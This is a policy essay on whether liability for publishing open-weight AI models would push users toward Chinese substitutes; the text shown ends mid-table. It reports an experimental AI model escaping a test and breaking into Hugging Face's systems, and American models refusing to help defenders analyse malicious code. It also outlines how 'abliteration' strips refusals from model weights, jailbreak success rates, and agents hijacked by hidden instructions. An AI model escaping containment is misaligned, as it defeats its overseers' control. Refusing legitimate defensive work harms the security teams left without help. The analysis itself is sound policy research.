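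Developers now build on Chinese models in the same way. Alibaba's Qwen team counts more than 300,000 models derived from its own (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). A Chinese laboratory that can start from Qwen or Kimi would lose little if an American company withheld a weaker model, but much more if the withheld model was better than any open Chinese model. The negative leakage from withholding weights is therefore greatest for frontier models, which American developers already tend to keep closed.

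### Copying a model's outputs

A developer can also learn from a model without having its weights. In distillation, the developer sends a stronger model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In 2023, researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 turning the smallest version of LLaMA into a chatbot called Alpaca. They trained it on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model whose weights the company had never published.

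The House committees say that federal investigations found major Chinese developers doing this on a much larger scale, using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from the best American models. They conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on such copying. The committees are not neutral, since they want the government to punish the practice, but the method plainly works on closed models.

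Weights are still more useful than outputs. Someone with the weights can query the model as much as they like, see the probability it assigns to every possible next word, and train it further. Online access usually provides only the text, and the developer can hide the model's reasoning or close suspicious accounts.

Suppose access to an American model's weights would bring a Chinese release forward by six months, and access to its outputs alone would bring it forward by four. If liability leads the developer to offer hosted access instead of the weights, the Chinese release is delayed by only two months. The delay may be shorter in practice, because the best closed American models produce better training data than most of the open models that liability would remove.

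Zhipu's model suggests that withholding a model's outputs from most people may not delay competitors much either. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, so Zhipu could not have copied its answers just by opening an account. Zhipu still caught up in exploit-writing within about five months, perhaps partly by learning from other American models.

### Losing users and standards

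When American releases stop, the people who would have built on them learn to use other models. Zhang quotes Hugging Face as saying that Qwen has become part of the default workflow of developers choosing a model to adapt. These developers write software that works best with Qwen, report its faults and publish their improvements. They also start from whatever safeguards Alibaba included. If an American company starts releasing models again two years later, it will have to persuade them to redo much of this work, so some of the leakage could outlast the law that caused it.

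Security researchers are already turning to Chinese models. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. It is reassuring that defenders can find a substitute when they lose an American tool, but American security teams may come to depend on models whose developers answer to Beijing.

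In Hall's article, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, goes further and argues that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from obtaining similar abilities. This is right about abilities that Chinese developers have already released, but less convincing about those that no open-weight model has yet, because withholding the first such model could still delay access by months.

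For most American open-weight models today, withholding the model would probably lose more in users than it would gain by slowing rivals, because Chinese laboratories no longer need the weights and developers elsewhere might well have used them. For a model ahead of every open alternative, the slowdown of rivals could easily matter more.

### Leaked weights

People who publish models anonymously rarely have the money to train a good one. Some instead post weights that a company meant to keep private or release later. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA models, the largest with 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Volunteers soon wrote software that ran the smaller versions on laptops.

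In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model, which the company had built on Meta's Llama 2. The largest model to leak was probably the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 mentioned earlier.

In each of these cases, the developer had either given copies to outsiders or was about to publish the model. A thief who broke into a leading developer's own servers could release a far more capable model, even the best anyone has trained. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of that kind as of December 2025. Security has so far kept leaked models less capable than the best.

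A leak undoes the benefit of withholding a model. Suppose publishing a model would cause 100 units of harm, and substitutes would cause 60 if the developer withheld it. A 5% chance that someone steals the weights and posts them immediately raises expected harm from 60 to 62, because a theft would cause the full 100. The leakage rate rises by two percentage points, compared with five for a model with no substitutes. Liability can reduce this risk if courts also make developers pay for harm from weights they failed to protect.

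### Fine-tuned models from anonymous accounts

Modifying a published model is much easier. Hugging Face hosts many "abliterated" models, often uploaded by accounts that give no real name. To make one, the uploader runs a model on harmful and harmless requests, compares its internal activity on the two to find a pattern that accompanies refusals, and edits the weights to suppress that pattern. The result usually keeps most of the original model's abilities and rarely refuses anything.

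An anonymous uploader can therefore offer a model nearly as good as the best open-weight model in the world. The House committees estimate that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. They also warn that people can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, which makes copies hard to trace.

Anonymous uploaders cannot go far beyond the base model they modify. Suppressing refusals does not teach a model chemistry that its developer removed from the training data. Someone could try to restore that knowledge with further training, but that takes suitable data and more skill. If every major developer stopped publishing weights, anonymous uploaders would be limited to the models already public. They could continue to improve these for particular uses, but would fall further behind the frontier each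 year.

### Training pooled across many owners

People without a data centre could in principle train a base model together by connecting their computers over the internet. In the usual method, each participant holds a full copy of the model, trains it on different data and periodically sends the others a compressed summary of what changed. The main drawback, as Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* points out, is that the model has to fit in the memory of every participating computer. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 72 billion parameters needs more than a terabyte, which rules out home computers.

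Macrocosmos, a company that organises such projects, splits the model itself across machines. Each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to the next, so the model can be larger than any one machine could hold. The company used this method to train Orion-100B, which has 100 billion parameters. The run used 48 Nvidia A100 chips in five American data centres, connected by ordinary internet, and reached about 65% of the speed of centralised training, according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*. TAO Daily covers Bittensor, the cryptocurrency network on which the project runs, so it is not a disinterested source.

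The number of parameters makes these projects look closer to the frontier than they are. A better measure is training compute, which is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. An earlier pooled model, Covenant-72B, has 72 billion parameters, and TAO Daily's *Templar’s Covenant-72B Becomes the Largest Decentralized LLM Training Run Ever Completed* says it trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That gives:

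6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations

Covenant-72B's training compute was a little over half of what Meta used for the largest Llama 2 model in 2023, and about 1/200 of the threshold in Beijing's draft controls. Better data and methods may have made Covenant-72B stronger than Llama 2, but it is much weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Orion would need far more machines to reach 10^26 operations. An A100 can perform at most about 3 × 10^14 operations a second, and a well-run data centre might achieve 40% of that. At 65% of the data centre's speed per chip, Orion's 48 chips would take more than 800 years. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found a similar gap for an older group of pooled projects, whose largest models used about 1,000 times less compute than centralised ones.

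Pooled training does not automatically put anyone beyond a court's reach. Macrocosmos is an identifiable company, and its chips were in the United States. An organiser who wanted to escape liability would have to remain anonymous and still persuade the owners of thousands of expensive chips to trust them.

A group like this could achieve more by starting from someone else's model. In 2025, the startup Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, by further training Alibaba's QwQ-32B on computers contributed from around the world. Most of the computers only had to generate and check answers, which requires much less communication than training from scratch.

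## Whether users switch, and whether the substitutes are more dangerous

Chinese developers publish many open-weight models, but liability causes leakage only if people who would have used an American model use a Chinese one instead. How much harm moves with them depends on the displacement share, the lead time and the relative hazard. Nobody has measured these for a model that a developer withheld because of liability, so estimates have to come from download counts, hacking tests and safety evaluations done for other reasons.

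### Downloads of Chinese and American models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), the most detailed count of open-model use, tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. It assigned each model to the region where its developer is headquartered and recorded download totals daily from July 2025. Chinese models overtook American ones that month.

| Region | Downloads by March 2025 | Downloads by March 2026 | Increase |
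|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1,150 million | 1,053 million |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 546 million |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 98 million |

Lambert and Brand also used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models and counts the tokens each one processes. OpenRouter supplied figures only for each month's ten most-used open models. Meta's models handled 37.4% of open-model tokens in January 2025 but had dropped out of the top ten by that August. They were still outside it in January 2026, when DeepSeek had 31.1% and the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2%, though some people were certainly still using Llama.

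Downloads are a rough measure of use. Any request for a model's files counts as a download, so an automated test that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds a year, while a company that copies a model once and serves a million customers adds only one. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of downloads. Lambert and Brand accept these limits but point out that downloads, OpenRouter tokens and the number of adapted models all show the same shift toward Chinese models.

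These figures show that users will readily choose Chinese models over American ones. They do not show an effect of liability, because American developers faced almost no liability for published weights during this period. Llama also remained available. Meta published Llama 4 in April 2025, and Llama's share on OpenRouter collapsed afterwards as better Chinese models arrived. Users who leave for a better model may behave differently from users whose preferred model is never released, because the latter might settle for an older American one. Much of the Chinese growth also came on top of American growth, since American downloads quadrupled in the same year.

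### How many ordinary users would switch

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, just after China took the lead, and they became very popular. Lambert and Brand compare each new model with the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. The larger gpt-oss model, with 120 billion parameters, had 19 times as many downloads as that benchmark after a week and 20 times after six months. By May 2026 people had downloaded it 37.8 million times, more than six times as often as any other model in its size class.

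Many users chose gpt-oss even though Chinese models were already available, so they evidently did not consider them perfect substitutes. Some may have wanted an American supplier, and others a model of that size, since Alibaba's nearest equivalent had almost twice as many parameters and needed more memory. Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that Western open-weight models generally win far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and ability. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, some of its users would probably have chosen a Chinese model, but others would have paid for a closed American one or kept what they had.

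Some large American companies have used Chinese models even though they have lawyers and could afford American services. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, have used them for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee, which investigated the companies, found that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy, though much of that use is hard to track.

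Research papers offer a useful comparison because scientists usually name the models they use. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles and found about 157,000 that used language models in research. Among 2026 papers that relied on a single model family, Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 22%. Llama's share fell from 12% in 2025 to 8.6%, and gpt-oss appeared in only 0.7%, despite its many downloads.

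Researchers' choice of model depends heavily on where they work. After adjusting for other differences between papers, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of the 2026 papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Of the papers with no visible link, another 18.5% used some other open-weight model, and the remaining 72% or so used closed models such as GPT.

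Both sets of figures can give a rough displacement share. Suppose liability stopped all new American open-weight releases, and the people who would have used them divided themselves among the remaining suppliers in the same proportions as everyone else. If they considered only open-weight models, the increases in the download table imply that 1,053 out of every 1,151 would choose a Chinese one:

1,053 ÷ (1,053 + 98) ≈ 91%

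If they also considered closed models and behaved like the scientists with no link to China, far fewer would:

9.2 ÷ (9.2 + 72.3) ≈ 11%

Neither figure is a good estimate by itself. The 91% leaves out everyone who would be content with a closed service. The 11% does not account for people's reasons for choosing an open-weight model, such as confidentiality, cost or the freedom to modify it. Those reasons usually apply to a Chinese open-weight model too. For ordinary users as a group, between 40% and 70% seems reasonable, though the evidence does not rule out a figure well outside that range.

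The share would be much lower if only one American developer withheld a model, because most of that model's users could move to another American open-weight model whose developer a court can still reach.

### Malicious users

Most of the serious harm comes from a small number of people who intend it, and they don't appear separately in any of these figures. If 200 criminals switched from an American model to Qwen, the change would be invisible among more than a billion downloads.

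*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Skill and money probably matter most to whether an attacker switches models. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, has about 3 trillion parameters, so its weights take up roughly 1.5 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter. A state-backed group can run it on its own machines, but a fraudster with one gaming computer would have to use a smaller model or pay a host that might notice what they were doing.

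In other respects malicious users should switch more easily than ordinary ones, because they have no compliance department to forbid Chinese software and closed American services are a poor alternative when the provider can monitor them. Their displacement share is likely to be nearer the 91% figure than the 11% one, perhaps 80% to 95%, as long as a Chinese model of similar size and ability exists. Smaller models are easy to replace, since Qwen alone accounts for 44% of downloads of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

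When no Chinese model can do what an attacker needs, the displacement share could be close to zero until one can. Displacement among malicious users therefore depends more on how long Chinese models take to catch up than on which supplier those users prefer.

### The UK's hacking tests

The best evidence on how quickly open-weight models acquire a dangerous ability comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. It compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.AI and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed American ones.

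The institute used two kinds of test. One consists of 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. They range from problems a data analyst could solve to ones that require at least ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts per task. The other is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must attack by itself from start to finish. On the range that AISI describes in most detail, a model has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times.

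| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None: weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

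AISI concluded that the best open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

The Chinese models also cost less to run. At list prices, one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one Opus run. Repeated attempts help only with steps that the model can sometimes complete.

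The networks had no human defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so a good result does not mean the model could break into a well-protected company. AISI had only a few such networks and regards them as weaker evidence than the separate tasks. It also could not tell whether a model that stopped halfway lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

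### Later hacking results

In the same month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the federal standards agency, tested Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

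That gap shrank quickly, although in July AISI had been unsure whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large advances that closed models made in the spring. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model scored 64% on an independent index of cyber ability, up from 41% for Kimi K3. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Kimi matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed frontier model that Anthropic had released in June, about five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November. Neither model completed the hardest network.

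The gap is slightly longer on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, where Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Estimates of the gap in general ability vary more. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the model about 8 months behind the American frontier in spring 2026, using nine tests of hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. DeepSeek's own choice of tests implied a gap of about two months. On a public software test, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74% of the problems and the best American model solved 81%. On a software test that CAISI kept private, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so rankings based on them may make a substitute look closer to the frontier than it is.

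### The lead time between open-weight models

These gaps compare closed American models with open Chinese ones, so none of them is the lead time in the leakage calculation. Liability for published weights would mainly affect American models that developers would otherwise have released openly. The relevant lead time is therefore the gap between such a model and the best foreign one that people can already download.

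Until recently, American open-weight models were far behind Chinese ones. In October 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open and the startup Reflection released its first model, Beam. Lambert writes that without these two releases, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. The releases roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese models. On December 1, Amazon (2026) published the weights of Ergo, which is stronger than both Muse Spark Open and Beam. The table gives scores from Amazon's announcement for six leading open-weight models. The business-task scores come from an independent leaderboard, but Amazon ran nearly all the other tests itself.

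| Model | Developer | Business tasks | Coding | Scientific computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 73.3 | 77.9 | 35.7 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 70.0 | 74.2 | 21.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI (China) | 62.2 | 69.5 | 5.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | 57.8 | 59.1 | 3.1 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | 49.7 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| Beam | Reflection (US) | 48.5 | 42.0 | 1.0 |

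*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in time. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a general index. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Ergo was 177 days behind, a difference of about three months.

Kimi's weights had been public for 27 days when Amazon released Ergo. If liability had led Amazon to withhold Ergo, anyone looking for the most capable open-weight model would already have had Kimi, a better model from China. Ergo therefore had no lead time in general ability, and neither did Muse Spark Open or Beam.

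A model can still be ahead for particular purposes. Amazon reports a score of 65.4 for Ergo and 58.6 for Kimi on private tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses. Amazon chose the tasks and has a product to promote, but Ergo may well be the better choice for some users. Ergo also has only about 1.1 trillion parameters, so it needs roughly a third of the memory that Kimi does. An attacker who could run Ergo but not Kimi would have to wait for a Chinese model as good and as small as Ergo.

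The gaps between closed and open models are more useful as an upper limit. If liability stopped an American developer from publishing the weights of its best closed model, that model's lead over existing open models might be three to eight months. The lower figure comes from Raschka's index and the higher one from CAISI's evaluation, with AISI's results for hacking in between. The lead could also grow. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on copying American models could leave Chinese developers up to nine months behind.

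American developers rarely publish their best models, so a lead time of zero is a better assumption for most releases today, though that may soon change. Ergo arrived less than two months after Lambert described Muse Spark Open as the strongest American open-weight model by some distance, and one more advance of that size could put an American model in first place. A liability law would probably outlast several such changes.

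### Jailbreaking and removable safeguards

The strongest evidence that Chinese substitutes are more dangerous comes from a 2025 CAISI evaluation, which tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones, including gpt-oss. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, so the results describe the downloadable models, not the company's online service.

Part of the evaluation used jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model ignore its safeguards. With publicly known jailbreaks, DeepSeek's models gave detailed help with phishing, malicious software and other prohibited uses in 95% to 100% of tests, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The American models did so in 5% to 12%. If harm were proportional to these rates, the relative hazard would be about 8 to 20, and withholding an American model would do more harm than good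 even if only a fifth of its users switched.

Someone who has a model's weights does not need a jailbreak, because they can remove the safeguards or download a copy that someone else has already modified. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) concludes that protective techniques can at best make removing safeguards more laborious.

The relative hazard for misuse then depends on how many people leave the safeguards in place. Suppose an American and a Chinese model are equally capable, but as published, the American one complies with 10% of harmful requests and the Chinese one with all of them. Once someone removes the American model's safeguards, it complies with every request too.

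| Share of harmful requests sent to the unmodified model | American model complies with | Chinese model complies with | Relative hazard (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 28% | 100% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 55% | 100% | 1.8 |
| 20% | 82% | 100% | 1.2 |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

The top row might describe teenagers experimenting with scams. The bottom two rows are more realistic for organised criminals or state-backed groups, who probably cause most of the harm. CAISI's jailbreak results should therefore raise the estimate of k only a little above 1 for serious misuse.

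Once someone removes a model's safeguards, k depends on the model's ability and can be higher or lower than 1. Each attack may do more damage if Kimi is better at hacking than the American model a criminal would have used. If Kimi is worse, withdrawing the American model leaves criminals with a weaker tool.

Developers can also limit a model's capabilities by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. This seems to protect against misuse in biology more durably than teaching the model to refuse. Casper and colleagues warn that the results depend on how developers do it, and one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. If American developers did this well and Chinese developers did not, k could be well above 1 for biological weapons, even among skilled attackers.

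The limited evidence on biology does not show such a difference. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it tested how well several models could solve practical biology problems that might matter to someone making a weapon. According to Zhang's paper on attackers' attributes, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models, and the Chinese models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 performed comparably. Withholding gpt-oss would therefore have done little to keep this ability from anyone willing to use a Chinese model.

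Chinese developers sometimes take precautions of this kind too. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks on software and reduced it before publishing the weights. This precaution may last longer than the extra safety training Meta gave Muse Spark Open before its release, if it really removed the ability and did not just make the model reluctant to use it. However, AISI's December results show that Kimi remained very good at attacking networks. A developer's nationality is at best a rough guide to how dangerous its models are.

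### Accidents and hijacked agents

The fact that safeguards can be removed matters much less for accidents, because someone who wants a model to behave well has no reason to remove them. The best example is the hijacking of agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, such as sorting email or updating a company's records. NIST explains that an attacker can hide instructions in a message or web page that the agent will read, and the agent may then send out private data or run malicious software. Although the attacker is a criminal, the company running the agent is a victim and wants its model to resist.

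According to NIST, the 2025 evaluation found DeepSeek's models far more susceptible to hijacking than the leading American ones. If a hotel firm answers guests' emails with a Chinese open-weight model instead of an American one, and the Chinese model follows hidden instructions more often, guests' data is at greater risk even though nobody at the firm has tampered with the model. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee say that Chinese models may also differ in their behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. The same could be true of any model with a long history of modification, and the committees want to discourage the use of Chinese models. But a hidden flaw would also do the most damage to users who trust the model as it is.

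Companies can reduce the risk by adding their own filters and limiting what an agent is allowed to do. Careless companies will not do this, so the model's own resistance matters most for them.

The hijacking results are old for this field, and they cover only DeepSeek. CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost but did not repeat the hijacking tests. The American models tested in 2025 were also mostly closed, and liability for published weights would not remove closed models. A relative hazard of 1.5 to 3 for accidents is a cautious guess. For serious misuse, 1 to 1.2 is more plausible when the two models are equally capable.

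These differences can decide whether leakage exceeds 100%. Suppose an American model with no lead time would have caused 80 units of harm through misuse and 20 through accidents. Malicious users move 90% of their use to a Chinese model with a relative hazard of 1, which causes 72 units of harm. Ordinary users move 60% of theirs. If the Chinese model is three times as dangerous to them, it causes another 36 units, and total leakage is 108%. If it is only 1.5 times as dangerous, it causes another 18, and total leakage is 90%. In this example, the accident risk alone determines whether leakage exceeds 100%, so hijacking tests on Kimi, GLM and Ergo would be especially useful.

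## Evidence from banking, hazardous industry, encryption and file sharing

There is not yet a case of liability for open weights whose effects can be measured, but governments have imposed other rules that covered some suppliers but not others. Carbon pricing is the most studied example. Rules on bank lending, toxic waste, encryption software and film piracy have been studied less, but each of these areas has something in common with model weights that steel, a typical subject of carbon pricing research, does not. The
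research on toxic waste also tests the effects of liability itself.

### Foreign bank branches in Britain

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with owners' money, known as capital, so that banks can absorb losses. Capital is expensive to raise, and a bank that suddenly needs more of it tends to lend less.

Between 1998 and 2007, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) set a separate minimum capital requirement for each bank it supervised, from 8% to 23% of the bank's assets, adjusted for risk. These requirements covered British banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks. They did not cover foreign banks' branches, which are legally part of the parent company and followed the rules of its home country, where the minimum was usually 8%. A foreign bank's London branch could therefore lend to the same British manufacturer as a British bank without having to meet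 an FSA requirement.

*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) used regulators' unpublished records on 104 regulated banks and 173 branches. When the UK's Financial Services Authority raised a bank's capital requirement by one percentage point, the growth of that bank's business lending fell by 5.7 to 8 percentage points.

The branches' response was harder to measure, because all lenders tend to lend more in a boom. For each branch, Aiyar and colleagues measured the change in regulated banks' lending to the industries the branch served, and isolated the part explained by the FSA's decisions. This method works only if the FSA was not reacting to the demand for loans. They make a good case that it was not, since it focused its reviews on how banks were organised and how they reported, and gave little attention to recent lending.

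A 1% cut in regulated lending growth led to a rise of about 3% in the branches' lending growth. The average branch lent only £630 million a quarter, compared with £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank, but there were more branches. That gives:

Leakage ≈ 3.0 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 33%

Aiyar and colleagues call this a rough estimate and probably a lower bound, because it leaves out loans from abroad and companies that issued bonds instead of borrowing from a bank. But it could be too high if small branches reacted most strongly, because the regression gives small and large branches equal weight and the estimate multiplies the result by the average branch's size.

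The 33% measures lending, not risk, so it is closer to a displacement share than to a leakage rate for harm.

Preliminary work by Aiyar and colleagues suggested that banking groups with both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain moved loans from the subsidiary to the branch, and that this shift was larger than the leakage between unrelated lenders. The AI equivalent would be a company that publishes its weights through a foreign affiliate. A court could hold the parent company responsible in that case, but not when users switch to an unrelated developer's model.

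Other regulated banks did not increase their lending when a competitor had to cut back. Aiyar and colleagues think the branches had an advantage because their requirements were already lower. This suggests that users of a withheld American model might not move to another American one. If liability makes publication expensive for every developer it can reach, developers it can't reach are better placed to take over those users.

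A displacement share of one-third is probably too low for a model with close substitutes. A bank branch has to fund each loan and judge whether the borrower will repay, whereas Moonshot doesn't have to fund or vet anyone when another thousand people download Kimi.

### Liability and firms that cannot pay

In 1973 Allied Chemical stopped making a pesticide called Kepone and gave the work to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned by two of its former employees. Kepone dust soon covered the floor of the plant, and both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River in Virginia. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, report that the company never paid, because by then it was worth $32.

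Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that liability encourages large companies to hand dangerous tasks to small firms. A worker who handles a carcinogen may not fall ill for decades. A large company expects to be around to pay for the illness, while a small firm can close before anyone sues. Courts and legislatures changed the liability rules in the early 1970s, and Ringleb and Wiggins examined how the rate at which small firms entered risky industries changed between 1967 and 1980. According to Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, they concluded that the incentive to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by roughly 20%.

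That would be a very large effect, but a count of firms is indirect evidence of evasion. Heavier liability can also draw new firms into an industry through ordinary market forces, even if every firm can pay its debts. The count also does not show whether more people were hurt.

Alberini and Austin came closer to measuring harm. They used state laws on cleaning up hazardous waste. Some of these laws imposed strict liability, while others required proof of negligence. The number of states with strict liability rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995. Over the same years, the federal government collected reports of toxic spills and the injuries they caused.

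States with a history of serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability. After allowing for this, Alberini and Austin found that strict liability appeared to reduce injuries slowly, by roughly 10% for every five years that a law had been in force. Without this adjustment, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as otherwise similar states.

They also found signs that the danger had moved from larger plants to small ones. In states with strict liability, having 1% more small manufacturing plants was associated with 1.24% more injuries, while the number of larger plants made no difference. In negligence states, injuries instead rose with the number of larger plants, by 1.73% for each additional 1%. Alberini and Austin took this as evidence that large firms were passing risky work to small ones. Large firms may instead have become more careful while small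 firms, with little to lose, did not. A later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* says more cautiously that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but that their number had not necessarily grown.

Total injuries fell even though some firms could not pay, so leakage was evidently well below 100%. This is encouraging for open weights, but the small chemical firms were in the same state as their victims, and inspectors could visit them.

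### What happens when a parent company is protected

In 1998, the US Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* made it harder in parts of the country to hold a parent company liable for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. Parents elsewhere already had similar protection, so the decision changed little there. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared subsidiaries' plants in the two groups of regions and found that stronger protection increased toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. This estimate covers the five years after the decision, according to a summary of the research published by PRI, a network of investors.

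The subsidiaries seem to have spent less on pollution control without producing more. If AI developers respond to liability similarly, it will mostly affect how carefully they prepare a release, and will less often stop them from releasing a model.

A more recent study found a much larger association. According to the Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*, each extra layer of companies within a corporate group was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This may be partly because companies with dirtier operations have more reason to add layers. The *Bestfoods* comparison is better evidence because the court, not the companies, decided who received the extra protection.

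### Oil tankers after the Exxon Valdez

Oil shipping is the clearest counterexample to Ringleb and Wiggins. After the Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised federal liability and let states set their own rules. Of the 23 coastal states, 20 placed no limit on a company's liability. Tanker owners warned that responsible carriers would leave American waters to small operators with old ships and few assets.

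Brooks tested the prediction that large oil companies would hand the work of carrying oil to others, using Army Corps of Engineers records of who operated the vessels that carried crude oil between American ports. The share carried by about 20 of the largest oil companies instead rose from 28.8% in 1989 to 62.2% in 1990, and settled at around 67%. The amount they carried more than doubled, from 52 million to 110 million tons.

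The figure for the whole of 1990 had already doubled, even though the president did not sign the Act until August. Companies may have acted in anticipation, since the public was furious and new legislation was clearly coming. Some may also have taken over the operation of ships that were already carrying their oil. Several tried to limit their exposure in other ways, by selling their tankers or moving them into subsidiaries with unfamiliar names.

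Brooks attributes the shift to vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for harm that another causes while acting on its behalf. Suppose a voyage is worth 100 if the oil arrives and nothing if it spills. A careful voyage costs 10 and has a 1% chance of a spill, while a careless one costs 2 and has a 2% chance. A spill causes 1,000 in damage. An oil company that ships its own oil must pay for all the damage, so it chooses the careful voyage and expects a profit of 99 − 10 − 10 = 79.

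A contractor with assets of only 500 would pay about half the damage, so it has less reason to be careful. If the oil company never has to pay the rest, the two firms expect a joint profit of 98 − 2 − 10 = 86, so hiring the contractor is more profitable. If a court would make the oil company pay the other 500 with probability q, the joint profit falls to 86 − 10q. The table also covers a spill that does 2,000 of damage.

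| Chance the oil company must pay the rest (q) | Ships its own oil, damage 1,000 | Hires contractor, damage 1,000 | Ships its own oil, damage 2,000 | Hires contractor, damage 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79 | 85 | 69 | 83 |
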